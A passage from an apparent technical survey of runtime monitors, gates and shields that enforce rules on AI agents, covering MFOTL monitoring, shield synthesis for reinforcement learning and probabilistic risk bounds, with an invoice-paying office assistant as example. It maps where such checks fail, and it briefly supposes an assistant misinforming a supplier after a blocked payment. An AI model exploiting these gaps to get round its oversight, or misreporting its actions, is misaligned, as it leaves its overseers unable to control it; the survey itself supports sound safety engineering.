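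In the six-step table, one approval permits payment of every invoice, as it does in plain LTL. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, gave a monitoring algorithm for MFOTL. Its predicates take arguments, with variables and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", and its temporal operators can carry a time interval, which limits how far back or ahead they reach. If approvals expire after 31 days, R1 becomes:

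G ∀i ∀a (pay(i, a) → once[0, 31 days) approve(i))

For any invoice i and amount a, a payment requires an approval of the same invoice less than 31 days old.

The algorithm extends the past-time update rule from bits to tables. For p S q with an interval from c up to but not including d, it stores each combination of data values for which q held, together with an age. When a new event arrives, it takes three steps:

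1. It increases every age by the time that has passed, and deletes rows whose age has reached d or whose values no longer satisfy p.
2. It adds a row with age 0 for every combination of values that satisfies q now.
3. It treats the formula as true for exactly those rows whose age is at least c.

"Once q" is the case where p is always true, so only age removes a row:

| Day | Event | Stored approvals (invoice, age in days) | Verdict |
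|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(17) | (17, 0) | complies |
| 20 | approve(18) | (17, 20), (18, 0) | complies |
| 35 | pay(18, €250) | (18, 15) | complies |
| 36 | pay(17, €400) | (18, 16) | violation |

By day 35 the approval of invoice 17 has expired and its row is gone, so the payment on day 36 violates the rule.

The monitor finds violations by evaluating the negated rule as a database query, which returns every pair (i, a) that satisfies pay(i, a) but not once[0, 31 days) approve(i). On day 36 the query returns (17, €400), which identifies the payment that broke the rule.

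A query with negation can have infinitely many answers, which no table can hold. For example, "Which invoices has nobody approved?" has infinitely many answers if any number can be an invoice number. The query above avoids this problem because it considers only invoices that appear in a payment. The 2008 paper also describes a version that permits negation anywhere by representing infinite sets as automata, but this version is much slower in practice.

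### Sums, and payments that look the same

R2 caps the day's payments, so checking it requires a sum over past events. In *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015) added operators for sums, counts, averages, minima and maxima, modelled on those in SQL. One of their examples has the same form as R2: no user may withdraw more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days. The sum operator groups the withdrawals in that window by user and adds up each group.

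Because MFOTL works with sets, identical payments count only once, as they did for Fong's automaton. In an example from the 2015 paper, Bob withdraws 9 and 3, and later another 3. If the events record only the name and the amount, the total is 12 instead of 15. The office assistant's payments include an invoice number, so two payments of €250 for different invoices would both count. But if the assistant paid the same invoice twice, the second payment would add nothing to the total. Giving each event an identifier or its position in the trace fixes this.

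A time window also doesn't exactly match R2, which refers to a calendar day. A cap on the last 24 hours is stricter, because a day's payments all fall within the 24 hours ending with the last one. It would also stop the assistant from spending the full cap shortly before midnight and again shortly after.

### MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu

Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe the program that implements these methods. MonPoly takes a formula, a list of event types and a log, or a live stream of events in place of the log. Before it starts, it checks whether the formula avoids infinite tables, and if not, it reports which part is at fault. The paper demonstrates it on a $10,000 limit over 30 days with this log:

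| Day | Withdrawals |
|---|---|
| 10 | Alice $6,000 |
| 20 | Bob $300, Dan $300, Charlie $2,000 |
| 30 | Alice $6,000 |
| 60 | Charlie $9,000 |

MonPoly prints a single violation, a total of $12,000 for Alice on day 30. It doesn't flag Charlie, whose withdrawals add up to $11,000 but are 40 days apart.

Memory use depends on the rule. If R1 has no time limit, the monitor must remember every invoice ever approved, since the assistant might pay it years later. With a 31-day limit, the table holds only the approvals from the last 31 days. It can still become large if many approvals arrive in that time, so a time limit bounds memory only if the rate of events is also bounded. For MFOTL in general, the 2008 paper proves that the monitor's memory is at most polynomial in the amount of data seen so far, provided there is a fixed limit on how many events can occur before the clock advances. Processing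 time also grows with the tables, because the monitor queries them at each event. Later algorithms for simpler logics without variables use memory that hardly depends on the event rate.

This overhead is modest for an agent session. In a study with Google, MonPoly checked more than 26 billion events from a two-year period, after researchers split the log into parts that separate copies could process in parallel. A session of a few hundred tool calls is tiny by comparison. In 2026, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues replayed recorded agent benchmarks through an unmodified version of MonPoly in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

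A monitor this complex can contain errors. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019), Joshua Schneider, Basin and colleagues wrote a monitor, now known as VeriMon, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They proved that its verdicts agree with the definition of MFOTL and extracted a working program from the proof. Comparing its output with that of other monitors revealed discrepancies. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) reports that the first version implemented a simplified form of MonPoly's algorithm. *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* (Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, 2020) extended the proof to sums and other aggregations, and to faster ways of combining tables. The proof shows that the verdict is correct for a given formula and log, but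 not that the formula expresses what the company meant or that the log is accurate.

DejaVu, developed independently, monitors rules that have variables and use only past operators. It uses binary decision diagrams, graphs that represent a large set compactly by testing the bits of its elements one at a time. Kekatos and colleagues note that DejaVu needs an extension to handle time windows. The basic version can therefore check that someone approved an invoice, but not that the approval is less than 31 days old.

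### From reporting to blocking

MonPoly reports violations and does not prevent them. For rules about the past, turning it into a gate mainly requires running the update before the action instead of afterwards:

1. The gate copies its tables and applies the update rules as though the proposed action were happening now.
2. It runs the violation query on the copy.
3. If the query returns nothing, the gate executes the action and keeps the new tables. Otherwise it refuses the action and discards what the action added.

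If the assistant proposes pay(18, €250) before anyone has approved invoice 18, the query returns (18, €250). The gate can pass this result to the assistant so that it can request that specific approval. A refused payment must not count towards the cap, but time still passes and approvals still expire.

The gate can record approve(17) only when the approver's answer arrives, but it is safer to count a payment as soon as the gate releases it and subtract the amount if the payment fails. If the gate waited for the bank's confirmation, two payments proposed in quick succession could both pass the check and together exceed the cap.

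The procedure is sound only for rules that meet Basin, Jugé and colleagues' condition that every violation ends in an action the gate can refuse. Rules with deadlines do not meet this condition. MonPoly accepts the rule that a manager must approve each published report within six days, but it delays its verdict until it has read the events of those six days. By then a gate can no longer prevent the violation, so it would have to hold the report back until a manager approves it. A gate that can insert actions can meet some deadlines, but not this one, because the approval must come from a manager. A policy for such a gate must therefore state which events the gate can refuse, which it can perform, and which it can only observe.

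With variables, a monitor also can't guarantee the earliest possible verdict for every formula. For LTL, the automata of Bauer and colleagues detect a violation as soon as no compliant continuation remains. No program can do this for every MFOTL formula, because it could then also decide whether any given first-order formula is true in some finite structure, which is undecidable. A gate built on MonPoly's method may therefore allow an action after which the assistant can no longer comply. R1 to R3 do not have this problem, because an assistant that takes no further action complies with all three.

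## Shields for reinforcement learning, 2015 to 2025

A gate that checks each action only against the rules and the record can let an agent reach a position where every possible next action breaks a rule. A shield avoids such positions by using a model of the environment, which describes what can happen after each action. An algorithm uses this model to compute in advance which actions are safe in each situation. Shields began in hardware design and then moved to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers in that field call the agent's learned behaviour its policy, but this report calls it a strategy and keeps "policy" for the rules.

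### Shields for circuits

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields with the example of a traffic light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The controller may be too complex to prove correct, but a small circuit attached to its output can enforce these three rules.

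Earlier enforcers don't suit this task, because Schneider's monitor halts the target and an edit automaton may hold actions back, while a traffic light has to show a signal at every clock tick. The shield therefore has to replace a bad output immediately, without information about what comes next. It should also change the output as little as possible, and only when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable.

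That moment can come before any rule is broken. In a small example from the paper, a system starts in a safe state and moves to a second safe state if its output differs from its input. From there, the next input alone determines whether the system enters an unsafe state. The shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it must correct any output that would move the system to the second state.

The traffic light shield took a fraction of a second to compute. Nine larger sets of rules were for a circuit that shares a data bus among several devices. Shields for six of these sets took up to four minutes each, and the computation for the other three did not finish within an hour. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the size of the automaton for the rules.

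### The safety game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). These agents normally have to try a harmful action to learn that it is harmful, so they need protection during training as well as afterwards.

The running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, the agent sets the inlet valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and after every change the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. Within these rules, the agent should learn to use as little energy as possible.

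The construction has five steps:

1. **Turn the policy into an automaton.** For the tank, the automaton records how much longer the valve must keep its setting, and it has an error state for violations.
2. **Describe the environment with a second automaton**, the *abstraction*. It specifies which observations can follow each action, such as the levels that are possible one second later. It can leave out probabilities and anything irrelevant to the rules, such as the heater's energy use, but it must allow everything that the real environment can do.
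3. **Combine the two into a game.** Each game state pairs a state of the policy automaton with a state of the abstraction. The environment and the agent take turns, the environment with an observation and the agent with an action. The agent loses if the policy automaton reaches its error state. If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the agent wins by definition, so the guarantee covers only environments that fit the model.
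4. **Compute the winning states**, from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm starts with all states except the error states. It deletes every state in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. Each deletion can leave other states without such an action, so the algorithm repeats this until nothing changes.
5. **Permit an action only if it is certain to lead to a winning state.**

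The game for the tank has 602 states. Solving such a game takes time proportional to its number of states and transitions, so the difficulty is how large the game becomes.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the resulting shield is sound and blocks no more than necessary. For every action it blocks, some environment fits both the model and the observations so far, and there the action could lead to a later violation no matter how the agent behaves afterwards. A less restrictive shield would therefore need a more precise model.

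### A step that comes too late to correct

Suppose the valve has been closed for some time, the tank holds 96 litres, and the agent proposes to open the valve. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in every second and nothing flows out:

| Second | Litres at the start | Action | Check against the rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | open the valve | complies |
| 2 | 98 | close the valve | violates the three-second rule |
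| 2 | 98 | leave it open | complies |
| 3 | 100 | any | the tank has already reached its limit |

A plain monitor allows the first action even though no good option remains afterwards, whereas the shield blocks it. In step 4, the algorithm first deletes the states with 98 litres or more in which the valve must stay open for at least one more second. It then deletes those with 96 litres or more in which the valve must stay open for at least two more seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to one of these states, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds of inflow raise the level to at most 99. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the agent may open the valve again.

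The three-valued monitors of Bauer and colleagues, which report a violation as soon as no compliant continuation remains, would not have helped. At 98 litres one still exists, because the level stays constant if 1 litre flows in and 1 litre flows out each second. The shield instead checks whether the agent can comply against every behaviour that the model allows.

The model also lets a gate enforce more rules. By the condition of Basin, Jugé and colleagues, a gate alone cannot enforce the overflow rule, because the last step in a violation is the water rising, which the gate can observe but not prevent. A shield can enforce the rule because the model includes a limit on how fast the water can rise.

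### Agents that can stop, and agents that cannot

If the agent can always comply by doing nothing, as the office assistant can with R1 to R3, a shield permits exactly the same actions as a plain gate that checks only the rules. Every state except the error states then has a safe action, so step 4 of the algorithm deletes nothing.

An agent that does nothing can still break a rule if its environment changes on its own. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Deadlines have the same effect in an office. Suppose the daily cap requires payments to stay below €1,000, and another rule requires the assistant to pay for any same-day order before midnight. The assistant has already spent €200 when it accepts an order for €500. It then proposes to pay an approved invoice of €400. This would bring the total to €600, which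 complies with every rule, but the assistant would then have to either break the cap or miss the deadline for the order. A shield would block the invoice payment to keep €500 available for the order.

This shield must also be able to make the last payment itself, because refusing other actions does not delay the deadline. Its behaviour depends heavily on the model. If the model allows the bank to reject every payment until midnight, no state with an unpaid order is a winning state, so the shield never lets the assistant accept an order.

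Look-ahead also matters when the agent has to finish a task. An assistant that must pay two particular invoices today can spend the day's budget on a third without breaking a rule, but then it can't pay the two it had to pay. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) presents shields for goals as well as prohibitions. These shields keep the agent out of states from which it could no longer be certain of reaching the goal.

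Such a shield keeps the goal reachable but doesn't make the agent pursue it. Carr and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps trying every permitted action will eventually reach the goal with probability one, but they give no limit on the number of steps. In one of their tests, an agent had to reach an exit while a faster robot chased it. An agent that chose at random among the permitted actions escaped in only 8% of attempts, compared with about 1% without the shield.

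### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions before it chooses one. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit several actions in order of preference, in which case the post-posed shield executes the first safe one, or picks a safe action itself if none of them is safe.

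The preemptive version needs a learning algorithm that can restrict its choice to a list of safe actions. The post-posed version works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. If the agent is still training, however, its designers have to choose whether to penalize it for a rejected action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Giving it the replacement's reward provides no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and a penalized agent may still propose some after training, so the shield has to stay in place in both cases.

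A list of safe actions is practical when a language-model agent chooses among a few tools, but it can't contain every safe email. A shield that corrects unsafe actions needs a suitable replacement for them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) leaves this choice to the user and suggests a fixed action such as braking or doing nothing. The obvious equivalent for a tool call is to refuse it and report the refusal to the model.

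Bloem and colleagues' data bus experiment illustrates why it matters to tell an agent that its action was blocked. A faulty controller tried to start a new transfer before the previous one had finished, and the shield blocked it. The controller wasn't notified, so it waited for the blocked transfer to end before starting another. Similarly, if a gate blocked an AI assistant's payment without notifying the assistant, it could go on to tell the supplier that the money was on its way.

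### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues compared agents with and without shields in four kinds of environment:

| Environment | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid with four bombs | no crashes, and at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | only unshielded agents had negative rewards |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | no crashes into walls or the opponent | only a shielded agent found the best route |
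| Car driving around a block | no crashes into walls | the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one still crashed at the end of training |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not with enough oxygen and no rescued divers | no violations with the shield, and the same score |
| Water tank | the level and valve rules above | all agents found the best strategy, the shielded ones much sooner |

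The shields for the two grids, the car and the tank each took about two seconds or less to compute. On the smaller grid, an agent given large penalties instead of a shield never reached the highest reward. On the larger grid, the successful agent submitted three actions in order of preference and received no penalty for rejected ones. Agents that submitted one action at a time, or that received penalties, settled on worse routes.

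These experiments tested shields under favourable conditions. The models of the two grids were exact. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. The results indicate that shielding need not slow learning and often speeds it up, but they do not show how a shield performs when its model is wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues say the method's main downside is that it needs an approximate model, but they argue that every method needs one if the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

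### When the shield cannot see the whole state

A shield's decisions depend on the environment's state, which sensors often don't reveal. Carr and colleagues' 2022 shield keeps a set of all the states consistent with the agent's actions and observations so far. After each step, it updates the set to include only the states that the action could have led to and that could have produced the latest observation. The shield permits an action only if every set that could result from it is winning.

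This requires a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. If the policy contains only prohibitions, the list may include transitions that can't happen, as long as it includes every one that can. If the policy also includes a goal, the list must be exact, because a listed transition that can't happen might be the agent's only route to the goal.

The researchers tested this on six navigation and collection tasks, in which each training episode could contain at most one violation. Averaged over the tasks, the number of violations in 5,000 episodes was:

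| Setting | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

When the shield faded out gradually, the agents learned to behave almost as safely without it, but a few violations remained. Unshielded agents that received the set of possible states as extra input learned faster than other unshielded agents but still made unsafe choices, because the set summarizes the past and does not show what an action will lead to.

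An environment with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets, so the computation this method needs grows quickly with n. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a map, and computes a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just beyond its border, so that its shield can determine whether leaving is safe. This division made it possible to compute shields for environments about 100 times larger than earlier methods could handle.

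### Several agents

When several agents share an environment, a single shield must cover every combination of their positions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. An alternative is to give each region of the environment its own shield. But neighbouring shields do not exchange information, so they may block harmless moves across the border and leave agents stuck there.

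*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) lets shields merge when agents come close and split when the agents move apart. The shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead so that they can keep up with the agents. In a simulation where 12 agents had to spread out to different targets, shielded agents never collided, while agents that only received penalties for collisions had about 38 collisions with one learning algorithm and 27 with another.

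The limited look-ahead weakens the guarantee. In this simulation, a faster agent needs a longer distance to brake. If braking takes more steps than the shield checks, the shield can permit a speed at which the agent cannot avoid a collision just beyond those steps.

The same researchers also replaced the hand-written model with a neural network that had learned to predict the agents' movements. The safety rate stayed above 90%, but some collisions occurred. This experiment also removed the agents' ability to brake, which may explain part of the difference from the results with the hand-written model. The proof behind a shield assumes a correct model, and the researchers acknowledge that prediction errors could accumulate and undermine the proof.

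### Rules that change during a run

The shields described so far enforce safety rules that are fully specified before the agent starts. A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each one adds a rule about where it may not drive. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for this situation. The robot sees a small square around itself, which the coarsest version of the model divides into 400 cells. Any combination of cells may contain obstacles, so preparing a shield for every case in advance would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games.

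The method instead prepares one shield for each cell, which assumes an obstacle in that cell only. During the run, it combines the shields for the cells that do contain obstacles, in two stages:

1. It keeps only the actions that all of these shields permit.
2. It deletes every state that now has no permitted action, then every action that could lead to a deleted state, and repeats this until nothing changes.

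The same-day order shows why the second stage is necessary. A shield that enforces only the cap permits the €400 invoice payment, and so does a shield that enforces only the deadline. After that payment, the cap shield forbids paying for the order, and just before midnight the deadline shield forbids every other action. The agent then has no permitted action, and only the second stage traces the conflict back to the invoice payment.

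Preparing the shields took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the resolution. Adapting them during the run took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, which was up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch.

A new rule can also arrive too late for the robot to comply. To prevent this, the robot's shield treats everything outside its field of view as an obstacle. If newly discovered obstacles leave the robot without a safe action under the new shield, the old shield stays in use until the robot reaches a position that the new one covers. Corsi and colleagues prove that this prevents collisions as long as the obstacles do not move, but as a result the robot sometimes got stuck in the simulations.

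An office offers less protection against rules that arrive late. If the company lowers the daily cap to €600 after the assistant has spent €200 and accepted the €500 order, the assistant can no longer meet both the new cap and the deadline. Keeping the old shield would mean applying the old cap for the rest of the day. The company therefore has to specify whether a new rule affects commitments the assistant has already made.

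### Who writes the model

Some researchers have tried to do without a model. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, object that game-based shields require too much human work and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the state and action spaces. In their method, users specify which actions are unsafe in which situations, and the agent learns to avoid similar ones. The user therefore has to look ahead instead of the algorithm. For the water tank, the user would have to work out that 93 litres is the limit for opening the valve. The shield blocks only the actions that the user specified, so the agent may still have to discover other unsafe actions by taking them. The method also assumes that each action has a single predictable outcome.

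Pranger and Könighofer report that shielding is still rarely used in reinforcement learning research. Their software makes it easy to add a shield to common training programs, including shields that permit an action if the probability of a later violation stays below a chosen limit. It generates models automatically for a family of grid worlds, but users have to write their own models for other environments. The software stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

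A shield for an office assistant needs to model only what affects the rules. A complete model of the assistant's environment is out of reach, since it would have to predict people's replies and the contents of websites. For the same-day order, the shield needs to model the clock, the running total, the unpaid orders and the bank's possible responses. The model can treat everything else as unpredictable, though the shield then blocks more actions. MENTOR, a system from 2026, applies games of this kind to tool calls. The model must not rule out anything that can happen. If it assumes that payments always succeed and the bank rejects one at 23:59, the assistant misses the deadline even though the shield worked as designed.

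## Bounding the probability of harm, 2018 to 2026

A strict shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, even if the violation is unlikely. This is why the office assistant could never accept a same-day order as long as the bank might reject every payment. Suppose the bank rejects one attempt in ten, independently each time, and the assistant has time for three attempts. The probability that all three fail is 0.1%. Most companies would accept that risk and would prefer a rule such as "the probability of missing a payment deadline stays below 1%".

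A shield for such a rule needs a probabilistic model, usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

### Comparing each action with a threshold

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, rate each available action by its risk. This is the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes the action and makes the safest possible choices afterwards. The shield permits an action if

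δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest available action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, with δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The safest action is always permitted, so the agent never runs out of options, even where every option is dangerous.

A ratio is a poor test when the safest action has no risk. The assistant can always decline a same-day order, so for any δ above 0 this shield blocks it from accepting one, as the strict shield did. A fixed limit on each action's risk avoids this problem but requires a fallback for states where every action exceeds the limit.

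Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the video game *Pac-Man*, using a model of the ghosts' movements learned in small mazes. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, because over an unlimited run a violation is often certain and the model's errors accumulate. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the share of games won during training rose from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, it rose only from 1% to 7%, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

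Computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by computing risks during the run, while the agent is still carrying out its previous decision. The experiments used a two-player version of *Snake* in which a snake chooses a direction only at crossings. In the longer version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps and has no guaranteed maximum, so the agent must be able to wait.

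Könighofer and colleagues also tested agents without the shield after training. Over 1,000 games, an agent trained with the shield won 698, compared with 870 for an agent trained without it. Penalizing a shielded agent for blocked actions during training closed only part of the gap.

### How small risks add up

Jansen and colleagues warn that their shield does not bound the risk of a whole run. It calculates the risk of each action as if the agent will make the safest choices afterwards, which the agent may not do. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example with three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can take a careful route or a shortcut that causes harm with probability 10%. The third step causes harm with probability 10% whatever the agent does.

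Suppose a shield permits any action with a risk of at most 20%:

- At step 1, the shortcut's risk is 10% + 90% × 10% = 19%, so the shield permits it.
- At step 2, the calculation is the same, so the shield permits the second shortcut too.
- An agent that takes both causes harm with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

With ten shortcuts instead of two, the probability would be 69%, although no single decision would exceed the limit. The shield fails because it allows the same risk at every step without counting the risk the agent has already taken.

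Keeping count helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that it cannot solve the problem completely. They want a shield to be safe, keeping the risk of the whole run within the limit for every agent, and maximally permissive, never interfering with an agent whose own strategy already respects the limit. If the limit is zero, the classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has both properties. But for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP for which no shield has both.

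The same proof works for an office assistant. Each session brings a request from customer A or customer B, with equal probability. The assistant can handle either request carefully or recklessly, and recklessness always causes harm. The probability of harm may not exceed 50%. An assistant that is reckless with only one customer respects this limit, but one that is reckless with both causes harm every time. When A's request arrives, the shield has no record of what the assistant would have done with B's. If the shield blocks recklessness with A, it interferes with an assistant that is reckless only with A. If it permits recklessness with A, it must block recklessness with B, and then it interferes with an assistant that is reckless only with B. A limit on probability applies to all possible runs together, like the limit on average response time in Clarkson and Schneider's work, but a shield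 observes only one run.

A shield can settle the question in advance by, for example, permitting recklessness with A and never with B. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield *saturated* if it cannot permit any further strategy without breaking the limit, and they prove that such shields always exist. They approximate one by starting from the classical shield and going through recorded choices one at a time, permitting each choice that keeps the worst-case risk of the whole run within the limit. The shield may change only between sessions, because if it changed during them, it could permit recklessness with A in a session where A writes and with B in a session where B writes, and harm would again be certain.

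In a simulated drone delivery with a 20% limit on risk, the classical shield permitted 21% of the agent's choices. The constructed shield permitted 66%, with a risk of exactly 20%. In a power management task with a 1% limit, a shield that subtracted the safest action's risk from each action's risk permitted every choice, and the resulting risk was 48%. The constructed shield permitted 79% of choices and kept the risk within the limit.

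Another solution is to make the agent allocate its risk in advance. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds a remaining risk budget to each state. With every action, the agent chooses a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current budget, and no budget may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state. An assistant with a budget of 50% could assign 100% to A's request and 0% to B's before either arrives. This keeps the risk over the whole run within the limit, but the agent has to be able to allocate budgets and the shield needs the exact probabilities.

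### From a transcript to a few facts

Nobody has exact probabilities for an office or a file system, but companies have logs of what their agents did. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses such logs to compute an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm during a task. The limit holds for every *controller* (the paper's term for whatever chooses the actions) that takes only actions the shield permits, so a company can replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

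The method first reduces the transcript, which grows without limit, to a short list of yes-or-no facts. For the office assistant, these might be "the invoice has approval", "the user has revoked access", "a confidential file has been opened" and "an unapproved payment has gone out". Four facts give at most 16 states. As in Havelund and Roşu's monitors, each fact records something about earlier steps, so the model can represent rules about order. The actions are types of tool call, including HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person.

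The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. **The facts are sufficient.** Given the current facts and the action, the rest of the transcript makes no difference to the probabilities of the next state.
2. **Harm is permanent.** Once the system enters an unsafe state, it stays there.
3. **Stopping is safe.** HALT works in every state where harm has not yet occurred, and it causes none.
4. **The environment does not depend on the controller.** The same action in the same state has the same probabilities, whichever model chose it.

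The third assumption excludes the same-day order, because halting before the payment would miss the deadline. The fourth is reasonable for a file system, which executes a deletion the same way for every model, but doubtful for an assistant that negotiates by email, because a supplier's reply depends on how well the model writes. The facts must also be accurate. When a fallible detector supplies them, other methods are necessary, such as the bounds in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026).

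### What the logs can establish

For each pair of state and action, the logs show how often each next state followed. The number of records for a pair depends on what happened earlier in the same sessions, so standard statistical bounds for a fixed sample size don't apply directly. Baheri and Wei therefore choose a number n for each pair before looking at the data and use only the first n records. If a pair has fewer than n records, the method treats its probabilities as completely unknown.

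The engineers must also list every next state that could follow each action. An unnecessary entry only loosens the bound, but a missing one invalidates it. Around each estimated distribution, the method then draws a confidence set with radius

√( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ ) ),

where k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ is now the accepted probability that any of the sets misses the truth. With 3 possible outcomes, 20 pairs, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 records, the logarithm is ln(6 × 20 / 0.05) = ln 2,400 ≈ 7.78, and the radius is about 0.125.

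The radius limits the sum of the differences between the estimated and the true probabilities. Any increase in one probability requires an equal decrease elsewhere, so the true probability of the worst outcome can exceed its estimate by at most half the radius, about 6.2 percentage points. Suppose a tool call can succeed, do nothing or cause harm, and none of 1,000 recorded calls caused harm. The upper bound on the probability of harm is still 6.2% per call. If the agent may make the call ten times, the bound is about 47%. A hundred times as many records would reduce this ten-call bound to about 6%.

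Large logs are therefore necessary wherever a single call could cause harm. Ruling out impossible outcomes takes far fewer records. An action with only one possible next state has a radius of zero and needs no records.

### The worst controller the shield permits

The last step computes the highest risk compatible with the logs, by a method known as robust value iteration:

1. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in unsafe states and 0 everywhere else.
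2. For each state and permitted action, take the distribution in the confidence set that gives the highest risk, using the risks already computed for one step fewer.
3. The risk of a state is the highest among its permitted actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the calculation covers the maximum number of steps in a task, T.

Step 3 covers every controller, even one that uses the whole transcript and chooses at random, because under the first assumption no controller can do more harm than one that always picks the riskiest permitted action.

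By the theorem, the computed risk is an upper limit on the true risk for every permitted controller, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, if the four assumptions hold and the list of possible next states is complete. When this limit holds and the computed risk at the start is at most ε, every permitted controller causes harm with probability at most ε. The limit applies to each task separately, so a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day with ε = 5% could still see 50 harmful tasks a day on average.

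Jansen and colleagues' shield doesn't bound the probability of harm over a whole run because it assumes the best later choices, while this calculation assumes the worst. The calculation gives 27.1% for the two shortcuts, so a shield with a limit of 20% has to forbid one of them outright. Jansen and colleagues objected that worst-case values might leave the agent without any permitted action. HALT removes that objection, although the shield may still be very restrictive.

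Baheri and Wei choose what to forbid by starting with a shield that permits everything and removing one action in one state at a time until the computed risk is low enough. They prefer to remove actions that add a lot of risk and that a task-directed agent would rarely need. The procedure always ends, because a shield that permits only HALT has zero risk, but it may not find the least restrictive shield. The same logs can be used both to choose the shield and to certify it, because the confidence sets do not depend on the shield.

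If the facts omit something relevant, the first assumption fails. Baheri and Wei allow the probabilities for the same facts and action to differ between histories by up to a tolerance η, measured in the same way as the radius. This adds at most Tη/2 to the bound. For a task of 10 steps and a tolerance of 0.02, that is 10 percentage points, twice a risk limit of 5%, so even slight dependence on hidden history can make the certificate useless for long tasks.

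### Tests on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a 7×7 grid with an unsafe block in the centre, where each move had a 16% chance of slipping and they could calculate the true risk exactly. Without a shield, the worst controller almost always entered the block. From 12,000 logged episodes and a risk limit of 10%, the method produced a shield with a certified risk of 7.2%. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%, and a controller designed to cause harm succeeded in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes. In 200 further trials with fresh logs, 100 of them with only 2,500 episodes, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

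Because of this caution, the shield forbade half of all state-action pairs. It would have forbidden a quarter if it could have used every record instead of only the first n.

The second environment was a simulated file system in which an agent had to make an authorized change in a production directory after receiving confirmation. The agent could cause harm in two ways, both of which break a rule about the order of actions. It could give itself write permission in that directory before confirmation and then write or delete, or it could delete files elsewhere and then send a message. The 4,000 logged episodes came from a scripted agent that never did either.

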